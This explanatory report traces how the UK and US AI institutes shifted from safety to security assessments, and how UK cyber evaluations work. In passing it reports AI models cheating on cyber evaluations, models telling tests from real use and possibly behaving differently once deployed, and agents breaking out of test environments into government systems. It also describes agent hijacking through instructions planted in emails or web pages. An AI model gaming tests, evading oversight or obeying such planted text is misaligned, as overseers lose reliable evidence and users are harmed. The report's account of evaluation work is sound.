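# How government assessments of AI widened from safety to security threats

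## What safety, security and threat assessments of AI measure

Advanced AI models are large computer programs, trained on text, code and images, that answer questions and write software. A model becomes an AI agent when a developer connects it to email, files or a web browser and lets it carry out tasks there. Several governments now test these models. The first bodies to do so included the UK's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, and its US counterpart, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. They were set up to assess whether the models were safe. Cyber and intelligence agencies have since joined the work, and the assessments now also cover what a hostile user, an attacker, a rival state or the model itself could do.

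A safety assessment tests whether an AI system causes harm through error, bias or unwanted behaviour, assuming no attacker. A security threat assessment evaluates the harm that deliberate, adapting adversaries could do with an AI system, to it or through it. For example, if a chatbot that advises patients on doses gets one dose in a thousand wrong, a safety assessor can find that out by asking it many typical patient questions and counting the mistakes. But this test would not reveal that an attacker could make the chatbot recommend a fatal dose by hiding a sentence in a web page it reads.

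### Where the line runs

Older industries have long treated safety and security separately. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) gives the example of aviation, where safety rules govern aircraft standards and operating procedures, while security involves screening passengers and reinforcing cockpit doors. The two require different experts and institutions.

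Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, apply this distinction to AI and base it on intent, with safety covering unintentional harm and security covering deliberate harm. Their example is a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so that the receiver will notice if noise has garbled the text. A checksum doesn't protect against a person who rewrites the message on the way, because that person can compute a new one to match. To guard against this, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

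*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes safety from security by what is being protected. Safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, while security means protecting the system from outside harm, often by hostile people. Qi and colleagues describe the two objectives in much the same way.

The two definitions usually agree, but they classify misuse differently, and misuse is what governments worry about most. Asking a chatbot for help writing malicious software is a security matter if the definition is based on intent, but a safety matter if it is based on direction, because the harm flows outward from the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats cyberattacks and biological weapons as a safety matter, under "malicious use", alongside malfunctions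 and effects on society at large. Khlaaf goes further and suggests that safety methods may suit the harms a model causes better than threat modelling does, because threat modelling aims to protect a system from the outside world.

For choosing a method of assessment, though, intent seems the better guide. A person who wants malicious software will rephrase the request if it is refused, whereas a patient asking about doses mostly won't. The UK has, in effect, used intent to set the scope of its assessments. The Center for AI Policy, in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), described UK AISI's new remit as harms with a clear perpetrator, and objected that this was like ignoring the safety of an aeroplane and worrying only about who the pilot is.

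Some people doubt that anyone can separate safety from security cleanly. A robot that fails to see an obstacle has had a safety failure. If an attacker caused the miss by sticking a specially printed patch on the obstacle, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) calls the result a "security-induced safety failure", though the collision is the same. Lin and colleagues add that a safety flaw, such as a predictable bias, becomes a security problem when somebody exploits it, and that fixing one weakness can open another. Qi and colleagues place users who provoke a chatbot out of curiosity in a grey area between accident and attack. Axios reported in *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) that researchers and ethical hackers had already been including safety concerns in their security tests.

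These arguments are persuasive about failures but much less so about evidence. One event can be both a safety failure and a security failure, and a single laboratory can look for both. But, as *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues, a system's good record against random faults is no evidence of how it would perform against an adversary who adapts.

### One failure in 10,000

Suppose testers send a model a large sample of ordinary queries and find that it gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000. That looks reliable. Now give an attacker 50,000 tries. Any one try fails with probability 0.9999. If the tries are independent, all of them fail with probability 0.9999 to the power 50,000, which is about 0.7%. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with probability

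1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50,000 ≈ 99.3%

and about 7,000 tries are enough for even odds.

Ordinary users will also get five dangerous answers, on average, in 50,000 queries. But these will be spread at random across people and topics, and most users will ignore them. The attacker discards the failed attempts, keeps the one that worked, and may be able to use it again.

Qi and colleagues contrast safety and security assessments in terms of averages and worst cases. If L(x) is the harm that follows from an input x, a safety assessor estimates the average of L(x) over the inputs people normally send. A security assessor looks for the largest L(x) among all the inputs an attacker could send. A failure that ordinary users would trigger one time in a million barely changes the average, but an attacker who can choose the inputs that lead to it may be able to trigger it every time.

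The 99.3% figure makes the right point, but it assumes that attempts are independent. In real attacks they often aren't, so the success rate can be higher or lower than that assumption implies. An example comes from tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of its user. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes an experiment in which staff ran an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet through simulated office and banking work and tried to hijack it into five malicious tasks. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt at each task, and 80% with 25 attempts.

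That rise is large, but far smaller than it would be if the attempts were independent. If every attack had a fresh 57% chance each time, the odds of failing 25 times in a row would be under one in a billion. The 57% is probably an average over attacks that nearly always work and attacks that hardly ever do, and repeating the second kind gains very little. The same could be true of the model that fails once in 10,000. If half of the harmful requests never got through and the other half got through twice in 10,000 attempts, the average would be the same, but an attacker with one particular request would have only about a 50% chance of success, however many times they tried.

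The error in the other direction is probably more serious, because treating tries as independent ignores what attackers learn from one try to the next. CAISI and UK AISI also did some red teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker. Their team wrote new attacks for this particular model using one set of office tasks, then tried them on tasks it had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one. The new attacks also worked in simulated settings that the team had not designed them for. Most published tests of agents still use a fixed attack, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), and defences typically look worse once the attacker can adapt.

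A company that runs a model on its own computers may also notice when a user sends 50,000 strange queries, and can close the account. This isn't possible with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, run and alter, because the maker can't monitor or withdraw the copies.

Singhal (2026) also argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that safety work can stop when the leftover risk is low enough for society to tolerate, whereas security against an adversary who adapts has no natural stopping point. The evidence so far supports this. In a public contest that CAISI describes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and every model was hijacked at least once. That result should not be given too much weight. If the attempts were spread evenly, each model faced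 about 19,000, and a model with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each time would still have had about an 85% chance of being hijacked at least once. The more useful finding is that the models differed sharply in how often they were hijacked, and that more capable models weren't consistently harder to hijack.

### From a model test to a threat assessment

A threat assessment needs more than any of these figures. It must cover an actor, the actor's intent, capability and opportunity, and the consequence if the actor succeeds. One example of an actor is a criminal gang that might use an AI model to break into a hospital's network.

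Model tests cannot reveal who the gang are or whether they want to attack hospitals. Those are questions for intelligence. MI5's *Threat Levels*, which explains how UK officials rate the danger of terrorism, lists capability, intentions and timescale among the factors, and warns that the available information is often fragmentary. Model testers still have to assume how skilled an attacker is and how long they may keep trying, but they seldom state these assumptions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reviews the published safety policies of twelve AI developers. One of them, the start-up Magic, specified a hacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Others referred only to "well-resourced" actors, and some described no actor at all. Zhang proposes that testers state the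 actor's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they begin. This is sensible, because whether a test should allow five attempts or a hundred depends on the attacker it assumes.

Model tests are best suited to measuring capability. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and testers usually score it as the share of set tasks that the model completes. The tasks range from written questions to practical exercises in breaking into a computer system, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cautions that written questions alone may miss the more advanced skills of a real attacker. A high score shows that the model can do the tasks, but a low score is weaker evidence that it cannot. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition under which a system has a capability if it would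 reliably succeed when it tried, so a poor result may only mean that the testers failed to draw out the model's best performance. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

Even a very capable model may add little to the gang's capability if its members can already break into hospitals. The important measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with other resources, such as a search engine. Researchers can measure it by giving one group a model and a similar group only the internet, then setting both the same task. The results apply to people like the participants, so experts have to judge how closely the participants resemble the gang.

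Testers can partly measure opportunity. Developers fit their models with safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters and account checks that should stop a model from helping with harm. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and testers can measure how often jailbreaks work and how long they take to find. Opportunity also depends on whether the hospital has updated its software, which testers can't learn from the model. For consequence, a test on a simulated network can show how far an intrusion gets, but people who know hospitals have to estimate how many operations would be cancelled and how many lives would be lost.

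The risk of an attack depends heavily on how likely somebody is to attempt it, which nobody can test. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) *Risk Lexicon* (2010) gives an example in which guards fail to stop an attack 10% of the time and security equipment then fails to stop it 30% of the time. The attack succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%, *given that somebody attempts it*. A model test usually yields a number that is conditional in the same way. If the yearly chance of an attempt is one in two, the yearly risk is 1.5%; if it is one in a thousand, the risk is 0.003%, which is 500 times lower even though the test result is the same.

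DHS uses the term "threat shifting" for how adversaries respond to an obstacle. If one government building is protected by barriers, they may attack the one next door. Similarly, if a developer strengthens the safeguards on one model, a gang targeting hospitals may switch to a rival's model or an open-weight one. A good result for a single model therefore doesn't show that the danger to hospitals has fallen.

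### Four questions

Government assessments of AI since 2025 have mostly addressed one or more of four questions, and the mix of testing and judgement varies by question.

Capability evaluations, uplift trials and jailbreak tests all help show what a malicious user could do with a model, as in the hospital case or that of a person who wants to make a weapon. Assessors can test the same model with its safeguards off, to see what it can do, and with them on, to see what a user could get from it.

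Security assessments measure what an attacker could do *to* a model. The user is often the victim, as in agent hijacking, but an attacker might also tamper with the training data or steal the model. Red teaming is the natural method because the result depends on how inventive the attacker is. A low rate of successful attacks can still be misleading. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* gives the example of a defence that stops 95% of attacks but also blocks 40% of legitimate work, which nobody would accept.

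A third question is what risk a foreign-made model poses to its users. Here the supplier, or the state it answers to, is a possible adversary. Tests can compare such a model with domestic ones, and CAISI has reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek are easier to hijack than leading American ones. But a weakness left in through carelessness and one left in on purpose can produce the same score, so telling them apart takes evidence of the developer's intent.

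Finally, some assessments measure propensity, which is what a model tends to do unprompted, as opposed to what it can do. Lin and colleagues count a model that pursues the wrong goals as a safety problem, because no human adversary need be involved. Government testers often treat it as a security problem as well, because a capable model that works against its overseers might adapt to their checks much as a human attacker would. Singhal objects to such language, arguing that saying a model "went rogue" blames a machine for gaps in the judgement of the people who trained it and set its limits. He may well be right about blame, but assessors still have to find out how the model will behave, and that has become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish between a test and real use. A model that can do so may behave well in tests and differently in real use, in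 which case even a very large sample of test results is weak evidence of what it will do once people rely on it.

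## How the UK and US safety institutes became security bodies

The UK and the US each announced a public institute for testing advanced AI models in early November 2023, as the UK hosted the first international summit on AI safety. Both institutes had "safety" in their names. By June 2025, both governments had removed the word and changed which harms their institutes would look for. The changes differed more than the new names suggest, because the UK cut one part of its institute's work and kept most of the rest, while the US gave its institute a different purpose.

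### What the institutes first set out to assess

The UK institute grew out of a government taskforce. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the institute's mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI, and names four areas for early tests. The first was what malicious people could do with a model, from hacking and disinformation to chemical and biological weapons. The second was how well safeguards hold up, and the department admitted that existing ones could not stop a determined person. The third was loss of control, meaning a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or resist intervention. The fourth was societal impacts: biased output, discrimination, breaches of privacy, psychological harm, manipulation, and damage to democracy and to trust in institutions.

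So security was included from the start. The department said, "Both AI safety and security are in scope." But two of the four areas, loss of control and societal impacts, covered harm that can occur without an attacker. In an early progress report, the AI Safety Institute announced that Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, would join as a research director to lead its work on societal impacts. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Rishi Sunak, when he was prime minister, had promised that the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

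The US institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards for industry. President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI that covered weapons and cyberattacks as well as discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. The Commerce Department asked the institute to develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers places to study new risks and known harms. NIST's guidance on AI risk, which predates the institute, lists managing harmful bias as one characteristic of a trustworthy system.

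In practice, both bodies leaned towards security early on. When they jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in late 2024, they looked at biology, hacking, software development and the strength of safeguards, but did not report on bias. The agent hijacking experiment described in the previous section also came out before either institute changed its name.

### The UK changes the name

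Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he explained the new name in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the name better reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

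The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists AI-made images of child sexual abuse among the team's subjects. Kyle also described work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence, on what models can do in sciences with both peaceful and military uses. The institute would draw on the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the wider national security community. It would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", though the founding paper had already covered open-source systems.

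Kyle excluded bias and freedom of speech but kept loss of control, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

The table sets these announcements beside the founding plan and the research areas that the AI Security Institute now lists on its website.

| Subject | Founding plan, 2023 | Announcements, February 2025 | Research areas listed now |
|---|---|---|---|
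| Cyberattacks | Included | Kept, with closer ties to the NCSC | Cyber misuse |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Kept, with Dstl as a partner | Not on the short list, but the institute still publishes on them |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Cybercrime only | Added, with a new team | Not on the short list, but in the 2025 research agenda |
| Strength of safeguards | Included | No mention | Safeguards |
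| Loss of control | Included | Kept | Alignment, control, autonomy |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Included, under societal impacts | No mention | Human influence |
| Bias and discrimination | Included, under societal impacts | Excluded | None |
| Privacy and psychological harm | Included, under societal impacts | No mention | None by name |
| Freedom of speech | No mention | Excluded | None |

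The website offers its list as examples, so a gap in the last column does not prove that nobody works on the subject. But bias is also missing from a fuller list, the six risk areas in the institute's research agenda of May 2025. The law firm Burges Salmon summarised these as cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence.

The UK institute's remit now includes crime and no longer includes discrimination, while its work on weapons, hacking, safeguards and loss of control has continued. It also funds alignment research, which asks how to make AI systems behave as intended, but the institute now justifies this research in terms of security. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* invites projects on how to stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security".

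"Societal resilience" has changed too, and less of the old societal work survives than the name suggests. The AI Security Institute describes it as research on how society can cope as critical sectors adopt AI. One study it filed under that heading, in February 2026, was a framework for evaluating the misuse of AI in fraud and cybercrime.

The government's motives are less clear than its decisions. That same week, US Vice President JD Vance had told an international AI summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). The UK then joined the US in refusing to sign the summit's statement. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) treats both the refusal and the institute's new name as the UK following American priorities. British ministers, however, said the UK had refused because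 the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not address harder questions about national security.

The timing fits the first reading but doesn't prove it. Kyle's decision to rule out work on freedom of speech is a small piece of evidence for it. The subject had never been among the institute's four priorities, so few people in Britain could have been worried about losing it, but the Trump administration was complaining loudly that AI rules were a form of censorship.

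### The objections and the record since

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, objected the same day. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director, told reporters he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from its institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and argued that neglecting such harms could turn the public against the technology. He also told Fortune (2025) that the government had previously committed to tackling these risks through the same institute.

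Ministers gave two replies that are hard to reconcile. One was that nothing had changed. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and *AI Security Institute* (2025), a ministerial statement in the UK Parliament, presents the new name as a better fit for priorities the team had "always" had. This is wrong about the original plan, since the founding paper names biased output and systemic discrimination as subjects for testing, but it is closer to the truth about what the testers had mostly been doing.

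The other reply was that bias work would continue elsewhere in Kyle's department, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance, which means checking that organisations adopt AI responsibly. Neither is an obvious replacement for a team that tests leading models before release. The AI Security Institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to its official page, so it and the bias work no longer share a minister by default.

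The founding paper argued that only governments can run some national security tests, because the tests depend on very sensitive knowledge. Testing for bias doesn't require such knowledge. A university or a charity can send a released chatbot thousands of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and compare how it ranks them. For a body with few staff and access that few others have, dropping bias is therefore easier to defend than dropping weapons would be. But this holds only if somebody else tests the most advanced models for bias, and Kyle did not name anyone in his letter who would.

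The AI Security Institute's publications since then support Birtwistle's view on bias, but only partly on social harm in general. The institute has continued its work on persuasion, and features a large study, published in *Science*, of how conversational AI changes people's minds. Persuasion fits a security remit quite easily because someone could use it against the public. The institute dropped its work on harms that usually involve no attacker, such as a hiring tool that marks down women.

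The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, had nearly the opposite worry. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf, did not mention bias in her statement on the renaming. She took the partnership with Dstl as a sign that the government was moving towards using advanced models in defence, and welcomed the prospect that the renamed institute might examine the dangers. She noted that attackers can exploit flaws in such models and extract sensitive data from those trained on it. She feared that piecemeal tests "under the banner of security" would pass the models as safe before they were ready, and wanted evaluation that was independent and "insulated from industry partnerships".

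The AI Security Institute has publicly reported weaknesses in AI safety methods and in its own testing. In October 2026 it reported that filtering dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight biology models works, but that further training by whoever downloads the models may undo the effect. It also published an investigation into one of its own tests that had gone wrong. In November it warned the prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

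Khlaaf's main concern was defence, though, and the public record is too limited to settle much about that. The AI Security Institute says in its research agenda that its work is too sensitive for it to publish all of its methods and aims. Any results on military systems would presumably be among the last to be published.

Her demand for distance from industry has not been met. The government announced the institute's new name and, in the same announcement, a deal with Anthropic to explore using the company's models in public services. A separate government unit negotiated that deal, but UK AISI tests Anthropic's models and advertises "close collaborations" with AI companies. It has a practical reason to stay close to them, since it cannot test unreleased models without their consent.

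### The US changes the purpose

The US began to abandon its institute's old remit before it changed the institute's name. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In March, NIST revised the agreement it offers to the institute's outside research partners, removing AI safety and fairness from the skills it sought and asking partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In American policy, "bias" had chiefly meant unfair treatment of groups of people, but now it meant political slant.

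Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. He said officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" for too long, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI would be industry's main federal contact for testing and would make voluntary agreements with developers.

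The Commerce Department told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also gave CAISI a task the old institute did not have, which was to assess rival countries' AI systems, how widely people adopt them, and the state of international competition. This includes looking for hidden backdoors in those systems and for "malign foreign influence" through their use. CAISI's published tests of Chinese models are part of this work. CAISI is also to represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

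The US remit narrowed in the range of harms it covers. It omits discrimination and privacy, and does not explicitly mention loss of control. The words "such as" leave room for other risks, but "demonstrable" makes it hard to include a danger nobody has yet observed. Kyle had taken the opposite view in February, when he wrote that the full extent of the risks from models themselves was unknown and that the UK could not safely ignore them. Later events have given more support to his approach. By November 2026, AI agents had broken out of test environments and got into government systems, as the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

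The US remit widened to include foreign models as a subject in their own right, but the larger change is in the purpose of the assessments. UK AISI's stated mission is still to inform governments about risk. CAISI has that job too, but must also help American companies compete and represent their interests abroad. These aims can conflict, for instance when a test finds an embarrassing weakness in a leading American model. The National Security Agency (NSA) now leads classified testing of models' hacking ability, which has reduced CAISI's role.

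### Testing by permission

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. The 2023 plan stated that the institute would not be a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. Companies would share information voluntarily.

The developer's consent matters because it gives the institute access that ordinary customers don't have. The institute can test a model before release, while the developer can still fix any weaknesses it finds, and can use a version without safeguards. Testers can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model themselves, but only the developer can provide such a version of a closed model.

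The arrangement broke down temporarily in September 2026, when the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners saw them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports a blunter explanation, "Because they're American companies". Washington may not have been the only cause, since Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

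The public dispute lasted 17 days. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, as relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told Parliament how the government had worked to keep its access. His statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), describes a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland and talks at the United Nations in New York. It confirms that the institute was testing the latest generation of models but names only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reports of the White House request had named OpenAI and Anthropic.

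Restoring the arrangement took a king's involvement and a trip to the UN. Since then, people have argued over whether a law would work better.

In its report of 18 November, the House of Commons committee praised UK AISI's work but listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten "critical gaps" in the UK's framework. The committee also pointed out that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that a company will disclose an incident, or that it will act when the government's assessment of a model is worse than its own. In the latter case, UK AISI can find a serious danger before a model is released and still have no means of delaying the release.

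The government has taken some steps towards legislation. On the day of Narayan's statement, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quoted him as promising to "legislate wherever necessary". A week later, ministers proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services such as hospitals and energy suppliers. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a modest measure for learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with details to follow in later regulations, whereas Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it as granting very broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests, and punish those that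 refuse.

Even on Smith's reading, it is unclear whether the amendment would secure early access. A developer could come under the law as a critical supplier once, for example, an energy company uses its model, but by then the model has already been released. The power might still apply to the developer's next model, depending on regulations that nobody has written.

Smith objects to the whole approach, arguing that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and can't risk annoying their developers. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. If new powers raised the British figure, the country's cyber defenders would be among those waiting for better tools.

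The delay is a real drawback, though the figures don't show how much of it comes from regulation. The harder problem for supporters of a law is that most of the leading developers, as the committee itself notes, have their headquarters in the US and China, beyond British jurisdiction. A UK law could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it could not easily compel a Californian company to send over an unreleased model that its own government had asked it to hold back. CAISI also has standing instructions to resist foreign rules that Washington considers burdensome. A statute would help most against a company that was merely reluctant, and would probably do little against a repeat of September's request.

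Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude instead that the institute should depend less on early access. They want it to support a British industry of private AI testers, building on Inspect, the institute's free software for running evaluations, and to develop ways of verifying companies' claims about their systems. Much of this would be useful whatever happens in Washington, but it would not replace what the institute learns from an unreleased model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also accept that supporting private testers would need a political decision to widen the institute's mandate.

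Andy Burnham, the prime minister, took up part of the verification idea on 30 November 2026, when he proposed that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk, perhaps from inside the companies (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind the November report, asked whether the companies would accept such principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. Burnham replied that people at the leading companies had told him intervention was needed. The government was still only asking companies to be transparent and offering the institute's help in evaluating their models (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had yet to pass.

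## UK tests of whether AI models can break into computer networks

UK AISI has measured how well AI models can hack since 2023. Its testers first asked chatbots questions, then set models single hacking tasks, and now increasingly use simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest network the institute had built, in every run they completed.

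### Single tasks graded by skill

The institute's basic test is a suite of 96 short, self-contained tasks. In a typical one, known as a capture-the-flag challenge, testers hide a piece of text (the "flag") in a computer system that has a weakness. The model must find and exploit the weakness to retrieve the text. Scoring is easy because testers only need to check whether the model produced the flag.

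Testers grade each task by the skill a person would need to solve it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, breaks down the 70 tasks the institute uses to compare new models with old ones. Eighteen suit a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst who knows little about security. Another 25 suit an apprentice with roughly one to three years' experience, 19 need a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight need an expert with more than ten.

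Each model gets five attempts at each task, and its score at a given level is the share of attempts that succeed. An attacker who can retry may do better than this average implies.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of these tests. Models succeeded at apprentice-level tasks about 10% of the time in early 2024 and about half the time by 2025. No model had completed an expert-level task before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded at them 73% of the time. However, the 70-task set has so few expert tasks that each one is worth 12.5 percentage points of the expert score.

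The scores also depend on how long the testers let a model work. They set the limit in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. For older models, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt made little difference. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explained in work with Irregular, a private company that also tests models' hacking ability, that those models soon lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from a mistake, so a higher limit seldom helped. Newer models keep making progress. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only when they had 10 million tokens or more. A low score under a small limit may therefore understate a model's ability.

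Faults in the test runs can raise or lower a model's score. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 records of test runs that found refusals and broken tools, either of which can make a model look less able than it is. Cheating can raise a score, and UK AISI announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that gets the flag by a shortcut has not shown the skill the task was meant to measure, although breaking the test is arguably a different hacking skill.

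### How long a task a model can finish

Skill grades are coarse and don't show how quickly models are improving. To measure that, UK AISI estimates a "time horizon", which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) describes the method.

The testers define the length of each task in the suite as the time a human expert needs to complete it. They timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and asked experts to guess for the rest. They then run each model on all the tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and estimate the length at which it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks like these. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

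Finally, they take the best models at each date and fit an exponential curve to their horizons:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then in months, and d is the number of months the horizon takes to double. In November 2025 UK AISI put d at 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. At the newer rate the horizon grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with about 2.8-fold at the older one.

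The February estimate is fairly robust, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. METR, a research non-profit that measures AI on software engineering, used different tasks, and its results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period.

Two models then exceeded the trend. Six tasks in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth as well once the testers removed the token limit. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or about 23 months at the February rate, but Mythos Preview came out roughly half a year after Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at hacking at the time, which explains part of the difference but probably not most of it.

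The suite can't measure how far the two models are above the trend, because a model that never fails has no measurable point at which its success rate drops to 80%. UK AISI says it doesn't know whether the jump is a one-off or the start of a faster trend. It also says that without the token limit, success rates would be too high to calculate a horizon at all. Because the limit restricts what the models can do, the horizons are useful for comparing models but are a poor guide to what the best model can do without restrictions.

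### Cyber ranges

Attackers usually have to get from one machine to the next, keep track of what they have learned and recover when something fails. To test whether AI models can do this, UK AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where testers can stage and measure an attack.

The range with the longest record is The Last Ones, a corporate network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and works without human help, using up to 100 million tokens. A second range, Cooling Tower, involves operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

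Testers count the runs in which a model finishes the attack. They also record how many steps it completes, usually averaged over ten runs, and how that number grows as the model uses more tokens. Partial scores are useful because a model can improve a lot before it finishes an attack. Earlier in 2026, UK AISI had tested seven models on its two ranges, and none had completed either.

| Reported | Model | Range | Complete attacks | Average steps, where reported |
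|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None | 16 of 32 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None | |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | |

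Finishing an attack is much harder than making progress on one because the risk of failure accumulates with each step. Suppose a model has the same probability p of completing each of the 32 steps, and a single failure ends the run. It then finishes with probability p³², which is about 30% if p is 96.3% and about 60% if p is 98.4%. A gain of about two percentage points on each step would therefore double the number of complete attacks.

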